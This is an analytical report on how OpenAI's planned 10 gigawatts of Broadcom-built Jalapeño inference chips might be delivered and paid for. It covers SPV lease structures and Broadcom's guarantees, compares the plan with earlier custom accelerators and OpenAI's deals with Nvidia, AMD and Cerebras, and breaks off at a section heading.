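Under Broadcom's outlook, OpenAI could finish on time even if deliveries slowed in 2029. The difficult year is 2028, when OpenAI and its partners would have to install about 85 rack pairs a day. Deliveries would rise from 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 to 5 in 2028, but the quarterly increase would be less abrupt because most of the 2027 chips come late in the year. If 60% of them arrived in the last three months, Broadcom would deliver almost 0.8 gigawatts that quarter and would need to average 1.25 a quarter in 2028, about 60% more.

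Anthropic plans a similar increase, from 1 gigawatt in 2026 to 5 in 2027, and its progress will show whether Broadcom and its suppliers can expand that fast. But Anthropic is starting from a proven chip, while OpenAI has to expand with its first chip and introduce a second along the way. If OpenAI's whole schedule ran a year late, it would have 6.3 gigawatts at the end of 2029.

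## Who pays for the chips

OpenAI can keep to this schedule only if someone pays for the chips as Broadcom delivers them, and the first 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $18 billion. The companies presented the plan as settled in October 2025, but The Information reported that they had not worked out how OpenAI would pay for it. They do not appear to have announced how it will pay as of early December 2026. Broadcom has since arranged two very large financings for Anthropic, which are the best guide to what it might do for OpenAI.

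| Date (2026) | Financing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | $18 billion for OpenAI's first phase, if Microsoft buys about 40% of the chips | Press report, partly from an internal OpenAI message |
| June 9 | Platform for more than 20 gigawatts, starting with $35 billion for Anthropic | Announced |
| August | $60–70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt, for Anthropic and others | Unnamed sources |
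| October 8 | More than $50 billion, or about $30 billion of debt, for OpenAI | Unnamed sources |
| October 26 | $63 billion for Anthropic | Announced |

### The dispute over the first phase

In May, The Information reported that Broadcom would finance the first phase only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40% of the chips, worth roughly $7.2 billion. Microsoft would presumably have rented them to OpenAI. The Decoder describes the demand as a way to use Microsoft's creditworthiness as a safety net. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, while OpenAI was a private company that had never made an annual profit. With Microsoft as a buyer, Broadcom would have relied on OpenAI for only the other $10.8 billion.

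OpenAI's private status had already complicated another deal. Its investor SoftBank reportedly had to cut a planned loan secured by OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders could not reliably value OpenAI.

In an internal message, OpenAI's Sachin Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term drag. A company that buys chips and rents them out wants a profit, which would reduce the savings OpenAI hoped to get from designing its own chip. Katti wrote that OpenAI was going ahead for strategic reasons and that the arrangement would apply only to the first chip, Jalapeño. That could still cover a lot of hardware, since much of what Broadcom plans to deliver in 2028 may also be Jalapeño.

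Microsoft had not agreed at the time of the report, and it is unclear whether it did later. Hock Tan named it as a deployment partner in June, so it had probably accepted some role. But it could provide space and power without buying any chips, which would be much less risky. By October, press reports on financing for OpenAI's chips were about private lenders. Broadcom may have decided to rely on its own credit instead of Microsoft's, as it had already done for Anthropic.

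The leaked message is good evidence of what OpenAI thought of the terms, but weaker evidence of Broadcom's final position, because the two sides were still negotiating. Within weeks, Tan told investors that OpenAI had contractually committed to the same 1.3 gigawatts.

### Broadcom's financing platform

On June 9, Broadcom announced the AI XPV Platform with Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms that lend on behalf of insurers and other large investors. Apollo (2026) says the platform is designed to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement included only one transaction, $35 billion for Anthropic to pay for more than 1 gigawatt.

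At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion. Apollo and Blackstone together managed about $2.3 trillion, but most of it was already invested, so they could not fund the platform alone. The announcement calls them "initial anchor investors" and does not commit them to OpenAI's chips.

It also left out Broadcom's role. Campbell and Pau reported that Broadcom was providing a key financial backstop, and the company disclosed the terms in its quarterly report. It had promised to support up to $29 billion of Anthropic's obligations under five-year leases. The amount covered rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays its rent.

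虎嗅网's *博通暴跌20%，市场在怕什么？* (2026) breaks down the debt. Banks provided $6 billion at one percentage point above the interest rate on US government bonds, and Apollo's insurer Athene and other investors provided $24 billion at 5.75%. Broadcom supports both portions. Another $4.5 billion has no such support and pays 8.5%, and investors bought it at a discount, which raises their return.

The difference between 5.75% and 8.5% interest, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, gives a rough idea of what Broadcom's backing is worth. That backing explains only part of the difference, because the holders of the $4.5 billion would be the last to recover their money and would have asked for more interest anyway.

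In August, Broadcom was discussing a much larger deal. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips for Anthropic*, citing people who had spoken to Bloomberg, put the possible total at $100 billion. SiliconANGLE noted that it was unclear which AI projects the money would support, so OpenAI could have been one of them. In October, Broadcom and its lenders announced a $63 billion deal, all of it for Anthropic. Broadcom may have dropped part of the larger plan or kept it for later deals. The final figure was well below the one reported in August, so the numbers reported for OpenAI could also change a lot.

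### The October talks about OpenAI's chips

Two figures for the financing Broadcom was arranging for OpenAI appeared on October 8. 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026) relays a report of more than $50 billion for the chips, with Apollo and Blackstone among the lenders in talks. 龙's *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化* cites Bloomberg's sources, who put the debt at about $30 billion. Those sources said the talks were preliminary, no formal process had begun and the plans could change. Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment.

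Both figures could be right if the $50 billion includes money other than debt, or if it covers a longer period. It is also unclear how many chips either sum would buy. At the $14 billion per gigawatt reported for the first phase, $30 billion would buy about 2.2 gigawatts and $50 billion about 3.6. But Anthropic's first deal, which covered complete racks, cost up to $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion would pay for little more than the first phase, and $30 billion would not cover it.

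The money under discussion would pay for 9% to 36% of the 10 gigawatts, depending on these assumptions. If OpenAI needs $50 billion for just the first 1.3 gigawatts, either the financing includes a lot of equipment besides chips or Jalapeño is much less of a bargain than the $18 billion suggests.

The lack of an announcement by early December is not in itself a bad sign. Anthropic's second deal took two to three months from the first press reports to completion, and at the same pace OpenAI's would be ready around the end of the year. Most of the first-phase chips are due in late 2027, but Broadcom has to order wafers and memory many months earlier. If the talks took much longer, Broadcom would have to pay for the parts itself or give OpenAI's place in the queue to another customer.

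### How a chip lease works

Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) sets out the structure of Anthropic's second deal:

1. A new company, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), borrows $63 billion. It has no other business.
2. The SPV buys accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in 2027.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic.
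4. Anthropic pays rent, and the SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay its loans.
5. Broadcom provides residual value support, a promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if the used equipment is worth less than they expected.

The SPV keeps the chips separate from the rest of Anthropic's business. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its other creditors could not claim the chips, because Anthropic would not own them. Broadcom gets paid on delivery, as it would with an ordinary customer, and the lenders are repaid later.

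The loans are split into senior and junior debt. Senior lenders hold the first lien, which gives them the first claim on the money from any forced sale of the chips. Junior lenders hold the second lien and get whatever remains, so they charge more interest. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI chips for Anthropic*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. That leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt, and all of the junior debt committed so far comes from Blackstone.

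Broadcom's support equals all of the senior debt. Its quarterly report describes its earlier backstop as covering the customer's lease obligations, which protects the lenders even if the customer stops paying halfway through the lease. The term "residual value" suggests a narrower promise that covers only the price of used chips at the end of the lease. Reuters calls the support in the second deal effectively a significant guarantee. 황 (2026), in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, notes that the companies have not disclosed the exact conditions under which Broadcom has to pay.

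The lease mainly helps Anthropic by letting it pay for the chips while it earns money from them. 虎嗅网 adds that the lease keeps the hardware off Anthropic's balance sheet, which would help with its plan to go public. That benefit is probably smaller than it sounds, because American accounting rules require companies to record most leases longer than a year as liabilities.

### If the tenant stops paying after three years

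A small version of the deal shows who would lose money. Suppose an SPV buys $100 million of chips with $70 million of senior debt and $30 million of junior debt, and leases them out for five years. Ignoring interest, the rent repays a fifth of each loan every year. After three years, the SPV still owes $28 million to the senior lenders and $12 million to the junior lenders. Then the tenant stops paying and the SPV sells the chips.

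| Sale price of the used chips ($ million) | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 |

The junior lenders start to lose money once the chips sell for less than 40% of their original price, and Broadcom starts to lose money below 28%. The senior lenders lose nothing as long as Broadcom can pay. In a $63 billion deal with the same repayment schedule, a default after three years would cost Broadcom at most about $17 billion and the junior lenders about $8 billion.

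Broadcom could still make a profit, even in the worst case in the table. It received $100 million at the start, so if the chips cost $50 million to make, its profit in that case would be $22 million. An early default would be worse. If the tenant stopped paying just after delivery and the chips proved worthless, Broadcom would owe the full $70 million and lose $20 million overall.

The losses also depend on the order of repayment. If all repayments went to the senior lenders first, they would be owed $10 million after three years, while the junior lenders would still be owed $30 million. Broadcom's maximum payment would drop to $10 million, and the junior lenders could lose everything they had lent. The lenders in the Anthropic deals have not published their repayment schedules, so the actual losses could fall between these two cases or outside them.

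Under the June deal, Broadcom can take over the lease instead of letting the SPV sell the chips. This would make sense if Broadcom could find another tenant willing to pay most of the rent. Finding one would be easier for a chip with many possible users.

OpenAI's terms may well differ. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, which Google and its cloud customers also use, so other companies would have suitable software if Anthropic gave up its racks. Only OpenAI uses Jalapeño, so a new tenant would need kernels for its own models, access to OpenAI's software tools and probably OpenAI's permission. The most likely buyer would be whoever took over OpenAI's models and still had to serve its users.

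The chips would therefore be hardest to sell when the lenders most needed to sell them. Lenders may ask for more support from Broadcom, a higher interest rate or faster repayment. Broadcom faces the same problem, which helps explain why it wanted Microsoft as a buyer for OpenAI's chips. OpenAI could reduce the risk by releasing more of its software, but that would help competitors use a design it had paid for.

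### The debate over circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a seller provides the money or credit that lets a customer buy its products. The sale adds to the seller's revenue and makes the seller look stronger, though the customer might not have been able to afford the products without its help. OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD, which involve investment or stock, drew the same criticism.

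In the late 1990s, the telephone-equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent new telecommunications companies money to buy network equipment. Many of these customers failed after 2000, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and future sales. Broadcom's exposure is similar in that, if demand for AI fell, it would sell fewer chips at the same time as it had to pay for old ones.

Campbell and Pau consider Broadcom's backstop riskier than Nvidia's financing of its own customers, because Broadcom has less money. Nvidia has also tried to shift the risk to others. In August 2026, it announced a platform with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over the long term. According to 황, those firms are supposed to judge the value of the computing equipment themselves, while Broadcom bears part of the risk directly.

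Bond investors have noticed. On August 11, Tom Curcuruto, a credit analyst at Bank of America, lowered his recommendation on Broadcom's bonds. He estimated that its guarantees under the platform could reach $370 billion by the middle of 2029, 虎嗅网 reports, compared with $64.9 billion of ordinary debt. (The article also gives a maximum loss of $42 billion if every customer defaulted and the chips were worthless. In that case Broadcom would owe everything it had guaranteed, so the lower figure must rest on other assumptions.)

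The cost of insuring Broadcom's debt against default also rose in August. 中财网's *博通AI融资担保致隐形杠杆激增 信用风险飙升* (2026) reports that five-year insurance went up by 28 basis points, a larger increase than for Oracle or SpaceX. That adds $28,000 a year to the price of insuring $10 million of debt. JPMorgan strategists warned of "hidden leverage", meaning obligations such as leases and guarantees that do not show up as ordinary debt. They thought these could reach a trillion dollars across the industry.

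The credit rating agencies are concerned but not alarmed. S&P called the June deal credit negative for Broadcom, which has an A- rating (Miller, 2026, *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors*). 虎嗅网 says S&P is inclined to count the guarantees as debt and could lower the rating if the platform keeps growing. Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk.

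OpenAI's deal would be at least the third that Broadcom has backed within a year. Broadcom's maximum support for Anthropic's two deals totals $72.5 billion, about seven times the $10.5 billion in cash that its operations generated in the quarter that ended in May 2026. If OpenAI borrowed $50 billion and Broadcom supported 69% of it, the total would rise to $107 billion, or about ten times that quarter's cash. These comparisons somewhat overstate the risk, because the guarantees will not all reach their maximum at once and Broadcom's cash flow is growing quickly.

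*브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다"* (김, 2026) reports that many stock analysts see the risk of Broadcom's $43 billion guarantee as limited and expect its shares to rise. Their view is reasonable for one deal, since Broadcom pays only if the customer defaults and the chips then sell for very little. It is less convincing for several deals at once. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, so a price war or a drop in demand could hurt both, and a flood of used chips would reduce each chip's value.

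Supporters also point out that outside lenders provide the cash, which was not true of Lucent's loans. Banks and insurers have their own money at stake, so they have good reason to examine a deal closely. But the senior lenders can rely on Broadcom's credit, so their willingness to lend is weak evidence that they trust the customer or the chips. The junior lenders' willingness is stronger evidence because they have no such protection. Blackstone had reportedly committed $9 billion from its own funds to the junior debt by early October. A similar commitment for OpenAI would be better evidence of confidence in Jalapeño than a much larger amount of senior debt.

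### How quickly the chips lose value

The junior lenders' risk depends mostly on what a three- or four-year-old accelerator is worth. 虎嗅网 contrasts AI chips with aircraft, which lenders have financed in this way for decades. Aircraft lose value slowly and predictably and have an active resale market. AI chips have no mature second-hand market, so nobody can check whether the lenders' assumptions are reasonable.

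New chips can make old ones unprofitable long before they stop working. Rubin already produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, even at ordinary speeds. An operator that is short of power earns more by replacing its older chips, even if those chips are free. OpenAI plans two more generations of its own chips by 2029, so the second could reduce the value of the first while OpenAI is still paying rent on the first.

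But shortages keep old hardware in use. As long as demand for computing exceeds supply, operators will run any chip that earns more than its electricity and space cost. Jalapeño uses little power, which makes it more likely to stay in use. With a five-year lease that repays the debt steadily, the chips need to keep only a fifth of their original price after four years to cover what the SPV still owes. The lenders would be in trouble if a large improvement in chips coincided with a fall in demand.

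### Whether OpenAI can afford the rent

The June deal gives an idea of what OpenAI might pay. Anthropic's SPV borrowed at an average of roughly 6%, assuming government bonds paid about 4%. A five-year lease on those terms would cost OpenAI $4.3 billion a year for $18 billion of chips, or almost $12 billion a year for $50 billion. Electricity, buildings and any profit for the SPV's owners would be extra.

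OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and burned about $8 billion in cash, CNBC reported in February 2026. The rent on $50 billion of equipment would therefore have taken up nearly all of that revenue. OpenAI also has many other commitments, and in November 2025 Sam Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported that OpenAI later gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for computing through 2030.

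OpenAI expects revenue growth to pay for the chips. Sarah Friar wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had risen from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI told investors that it expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. By early December 2026 these figures were almost a year old, and both revenue and spending had probably risen a great deal. But the rent on most of the first-phase chips would not begin until late 2027, so OpenAI's revenue in 2028 matters more than its revenue in 2025. If revenue tripled from $13 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2028, the rent on $50 billion of equipment would take up about 30% of that year's revenue.

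Lower costs per token would help too. At the October 2025 estimate, 1.3 gigawatts of GPUs would cost nearly $11 billion a year to rent, so OpenAI would save more than $6 billion a year if the two prices cover similar equipment. But it would save this money only where custom chips replaced GPUs, and it plans to keep buying GPUs, so its total spending will go up.

A lease also fixes the cost in advance, while revenue can change from month to month. If OpenAI had to start paying when the racks arrived, and the data center had no power yet, it would owe rent before it had any tokens to sell. Lenders worried about this could require the site to be ready before they release the money. The financing would then depend on the same grid connections that already limit the plan.

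Financing the first phase would still leave most of the 10 gigawatts without funding. If Broadcom delivers on its current schedule at $14 billion per gigawatt and backs 69% of the cost, and if each lease is repaid evenly over five years, its guarantees for OpenAI alone would reach about $73 billion at the end of 2029. That is more than all of its ordinary debt in August 2026. It would have similar or larger guarantees for Anthropic at the same time.

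Whether Broadcom will take on that much depends partly on how well Anthropic's leases perform, because Anthropic will have been paying rent for a year or more before most of OpenAI's chips arrive. OpenAI could also need less help by then if it sells shares to pay for some of the chips. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet that published 龙's article reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI could raise $18 billion by selling about 1.5% of the company.

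## How other custom chips and other OpenAI supply deals have fared

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta began designing their own AI accelerators years before OpenAI and could pay for the work from their profits, yet their results range from a clear success to a chip that Meta abandoned. These results can help lenders judge Jalapeño's chances. OpenAI's other supply deals are also useful for comparison, because the largest has changed a great deal since its announcement.

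### Four earlier custom accelerators

| | First use | Time to 100,000 chips or more | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2015 | Within the first generation | Anthropic alone due to get 1 gigawatt in 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | 2022 | 2–3 years | 1.4 million second-generation chips by February 2026 |
| Microsoft Maia | 2024 | Not disclosed | Second generation in service since January 2026 |
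| Meta MTIA | 2024 | About 2 years or less | Hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2026 |

Google put its first TPU into service 15 months after starting the design. Like Jalapeño, it did only inference. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that it ran the company's own models 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs of its day. They had expected to build fewer than 10,000 but built more than 100,000. The chip's main weakness was slow memory. The engineers calculated that the type of memory already used in GPUs would have roughly tripled its speed, and the second TPU used HBM.

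Amazon had made an inference chip, Inferentia, before it offered the first Trainium to customers in 2022. Few customers adopted Trainium, largely because Nvidia's software was easier to use. Trainium2 did much better after Anthropic, which needed enormous amounts of computing, helped to tune the software. Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips about 14 months after their general release. At roughly 500 watts each, they add up to 0.7 gigawatts of rated chip power, about the same as the million Jalapeño chips that Broadcom plans to deliver in 2027. The pace of the first phase of OpenAI's plan therefore has a precedent, but Amazon had already made three accelerators before Trainium2.

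Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had used it mainly for internal tests and that the next one was at least six months late. The reasons for the delay included staff turnover and design changes, some of which OpenAI had asked for. Microsoft launched the second chip, Maia 200, in January 2026 and planned to run OpenAI's models on it. Maia 200 has as much memory as Jalapeño but less than half the bandwidth.

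Meta dropped an inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small trial and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It had more success with later chips in its MTIA series, which it uses to choose the posts and advertisements that users see. That work is narrow and steady, and Meta has a huge amount of it. Meta extended the series to generative AI only after that success.

None of these companies tried to deploy a first chip on the scale OpenAI plans. Google's first TPU was rated at 75 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw 7.5 megawatts. OpenAI's first phase is about 100 times as large by the same measure.

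### Why first generations often disappoint

Chip designers have to guess what models will need two or three years later. Microsoft designed its first Maia before large language models dominated its AI business, and Meta's needs changed while its engineers were designing its chip. Jalapeño is less exposed to this problem because OpenAI designed it recently and develops many of the models it will run. It also avoids the first TPU's weakness, limited memory bandwidth, because high bandwidth is its greatest strength. OpenAI has made more progress on software than Amazon had with the first Trainium, but nobody has published tests of Jalapeño on long agent sessions.

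A delay could still hurt Jalapeño, as it did Maia 200. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). OpenAI expects most of its 2027 chips near the end of the year, so a six-month delay would leave them competing with Feynman, and they could then be a poor purchase even if they worked as designed.

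Large deployments also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. An error that stops each chip once every five years would appear about once every two months in a group of 32 chips, but about 550 times a day among a million. Each failure could also interrupt other chips working on the same model. Google and Amazon had years to learn how to handle such failures before they reached gigawatt scale, while OpenAI plans to learn during its first large deployment.

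Meta went back to GPUs when its own chip disappointed. OpenAI could do the same because it has agreements for other companies' chips, but it is so short of computing capacity that even a mediocre Jalapeño would probably be worth running. If the first chip is poor, OpenAI is more likely to buy fewer and wait for the second generation than to cancel the program.

### Nvidia's changing deal with OpenAI

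On September 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. Roytburg (2025) reported that in December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage.

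Jensen Huang went further on February 1, 2026, telling reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later that month, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the original framework. A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirmed a $30 billion investment by Nvidia. It also announced that OpenAI would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training.

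Nvidia's planned hardware sales had not shrunk, although its investment had fallen by 70%. In August, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, with a possible increase to 16. It valued this at roughly $600 billion. The total may include systems that OpenAI already used before the letter of intent, so it does not prove that the original 10 gigawatts grew.

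Nvidia has also guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments for PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio, and will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. The campus's planned size is 8 gigawatts of IT power, arriving in phases from 2028 (NVIDIA, 2026). The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts and is capped at $105 billion, according to a summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing by Hudson Labs, a financial research company.

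*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) contrasts this with the roughly $250 billion that Nvidia had reportedly considered, and connects the deal with fears of artificial demand for chips. Much of the difference could be because the guarantee covers fewer gigawatts. At the same rate per gigawatt, guaranteeing all 8 would have cost up to $198 billion.

Nvidia became the only supplier of computing hardware at the site in return for its guarantee. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, concludes that this closes the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline to AMD and Broadcom. He counts all 8 gigawatts as Nvidia's, but Nvidia includes the last 3.75 gigawatts in its own total only if it extends its guarantee, so some of that capacity might still be open to other chips.

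The restriction makes it harder to find sites for Jalapeño, especially in 2028 and 2029. But OpenAI might not have been able to lease such a large campus without Nvidia's credit, and it can put Nvidia's systems there to keep more space free for its own chips elsewhere.

Nvidia has the clearest record of delivering chips to OpenAI. OpenAI runs earlier generations of Nvidia chips in several companies' data centers, and Nvidia announced in November that its newer Vera Rubin systems had shipped. Neither company has said how many of the new systems OpenAI has received, so it is unclear whether the first gigawatt is on schedule.

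### AMD and Cerebras

AMD's initial agreement with OpenAI was firmer than Nvidia's. On October 6, 2025, AMD (2025) announced a "definitive agreement" under which OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several generations. The first gigawatt was to start arriving in the second half of 2026.

AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* reports that it covers up to 160 million shares, almost a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys more chips. AMD's share price must also reach targets of up to $600, and OpenAI must meet milestones of its own, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised AMD.

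At $600 a share, OpenAI's warrant for 160 million AMD shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. That is more than the reported $14 billion cost per gigawatt of Jalapeño's first phase. AMD's shareholders would in effect pay for a large part of OpenAI's hardware, but only if the share price rose far enough.

AMD has delivered less hardware than the headline might suggest. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) reports that AMD was expanding production of its Helios racks in the last quarter of 2026, when it expected total revenue of about $17 billion. At the press estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, that revenue would cover only about half a gigawatt. Even at half that price, AMD would have to send almost everything it made to OpenAI to deliver a full gigawatt that quarter. AMD's data center revenue nevertheless rose 97% in a year to a record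 $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

Cerebras, a much smaller company, makes an accelerator for very fast inference. Each chip takes up most of a silicon wafer and is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) described a deal for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras would install and host for OpenAI in stages through 2028. People familiar with the matter valued the deal at more than $10 billion.

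Three months later, Cerebras disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that the deal was worth more than $20 billion. Either the terms had changed or the early estimate was far too low. Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* says the contract obliges OpenAI to buy all 750 megawatts and lets it expand to 2 gigawatts by 2030. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants for up to 33.4 million shares. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest and will waive the interest if Cerebras repays by delivering computing capacity.

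OpenAI started using Cerebras's hardware quickly. In February 2026 it released a preview of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark running on Cerebras chips, and it later ran the same model on Jalapeño samples in its lab. Cerebras already had a working product and data centers, so its speed is weak evidence of how soon Broadcom can deliver a new chip.

### How Broadcom's terms compare

| | Broadcom | Nvidia | AMD | Cerebras |
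|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Size (GW) | 10 | At least 10, now about 12 in total | 6 | 0.75, with an option on 1.25 more |
| Status when announced | Chip agreements signed; term sheet for racks | Letter of intent | Definitive agreement | Signed contract |
| Supplier's investment or shares for OpenAI | None at signing | $30 billion investment | Warrant for up to 160 million shares | Warrant for up to 33.4 million shares |
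| Loans and guarantees | Chip financing in early talks | Guarantee of up to $105 billion for a site | None announced | $1 billion loan from OpenAI |
| Planned period | Late 2026 to 2029 | Through 2030 | From late 2026 | Through 2028 |
| Hardware by early December 2026 | No production racks announced | Earlier GPUs in wide use; Rubin shipping | Helios production increasing | In use since February 2026 |

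The smallest deal has the clearest purchase obligation. In the other three, the gigawatt totals are mostly plans that OpenAI expects to fulfill over several generations of hardware. The companies have changed the financing more readily than the amount of hardware, which suits OpenAI because it wants more computing than it can afford.

Broadcom differs from the other suppliers because it can sell Jalapeño only to OpenAI. If OpenAI postponed an order, Nvidia could offer the GPUs to another customer, but Broadcom would have to hold the finished Jalapeño chips or write them off. Broadcom therefore has more reason to want firm commitments from OpenAI before starting production, and the plan is more likely to shrink before production starts than after.

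### What a chip of its own gives OpenAI

Friar describes Jalapeño as a "credible first-party path" alongside other companies' accelerators. She says having a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices in check as market conditions change. A seller offers better terms when it believes the buyer could go elsewhere, and a working chip is stronger evidence of that than a planned one.

In theory, Jalapeño could pay for itself without replacing many GPUs if it led Nvidia to give OpenAI even a small discount. A 3% discount on $600 billion of Nvidia hardware would save OpenAI $18 billion, the reported cost of Jalapeño's first phase. Nvidia could afford this, since its gross margin is about 75%.

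There is no public evidence of such a discount. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026, slightly higher than a year earlier. OpenAI's bargaining power may instead have helped it get Nvidia's investment and guarantee, or AMD's warrant. But both suppliers had other reasons to help a very large customer, so it is impossible to tell how much OpenAI's chip program contributed.

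OpenAI has less leverage over Nvidia while accelerators are scarce, because Nvidia can sell its chips to other customers. OpenAI also has less leverage in training, because Jalapeño is not designed for it. Of the 5 gigawatts of capacity OpenAI announced with Nvidia in February, 3 were for inference, so Jalapeño could compete for at most 60%.

In the same February funding round, Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to use at least 2 gigawatts of Amazon's custom Trainium chips, Tom's Hardware reports. The deal gives OpenAI another alternative to Nvidia. But if demand grows more slowly than OpenAI expects, Jalapeño will compete with all of these commitments for OpenAI's budget.

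### Who else can use Jalapeño

OpenAI is keeping the chip for itself for now, so outsiders can benefit from it only by using OpenAI's services. Richard Ho told Axios that the company needed so many chips that he could not imagine when it would be able to sell any. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that OpenAI left open the possibility of a wider release later.

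Having no outside customers for its chip saves OpenAI the work of supporting other companies' programs, but it also means OpenAI won't have those customers to find faults, write software or share the cost of the design. Anthropic, a large outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chip, helped make that chip a success.

Microsoft is a partial exception. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's agreement with OpenAI gave it access to all of OpenAI's chip designs except those for consumer hardware. He planned for Microsoft to build OpenAI's designs first and then extend them. In April 2026, the companies revised their agreement, keeping Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but making it non-exclusive. They have not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot tell how long Microsoft's rights to the chip designs last or whether those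 rights cover Broadcom's contributions.

If those rights are broad, OpenAI has paid for a design that a competitor can use. But broad rights would also make Microsoft a more plausible buyer or tenant for Jalapeño racks, which could reassure lenders who worry that only OpenAI could run the chips. Microsoft would still need Broadcom and TSMC to make chips from the design, and it has its own Maia program to support.

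### Whether Nvidia will lose business

Nvidia estimates $600 billion in revenue from 12 to 16 gigawatts, or $37.5 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. If every Jalapeño replaced Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would lose $49 billion to $65 billion in sales on the first 1.3 gigawatts, which is 11% to 14% of a year's revenue at its October 2026 rate. It would lose $375 billion to $500 billion over several years on the full 10 gigawatts.

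Other customers could switch too. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have their own chips. Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with 15 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, and Axios reports that Anthropic has confirmed plans to design chips in-house.

So far, demand has grown fast enough for both kinds of chip. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the October quarter. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, raised the company's growth forecast for its next financial year from 70% to about 75%. That growth would add well over $200 billion in revenue in one year, several times what Jalapeño's first phase could take from Nvidia. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

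However, Nvidia's sales are higher than its customers could afford without its help. It has invested in OpenAI, guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and promised some cloud companies to buy capacity they cannot sell. By July, it had committed $279 billion to supplies and manufacturing capacity, more than twice as much as three months earlier. If demand slowed, Nvidia would have a strong reason to cut prices. Lower prices would weaken the case for Jalapeño just as OpenAI was trying to expand it.

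Nvidia can lose part of the inference market and still grow if the total market expands quickly enough. Serious competition would probably affect its profit margin before its revenue, but its gross margin fell by only 0.2 percentage points between the July and October quarters.

### How much these cases can support a forecast

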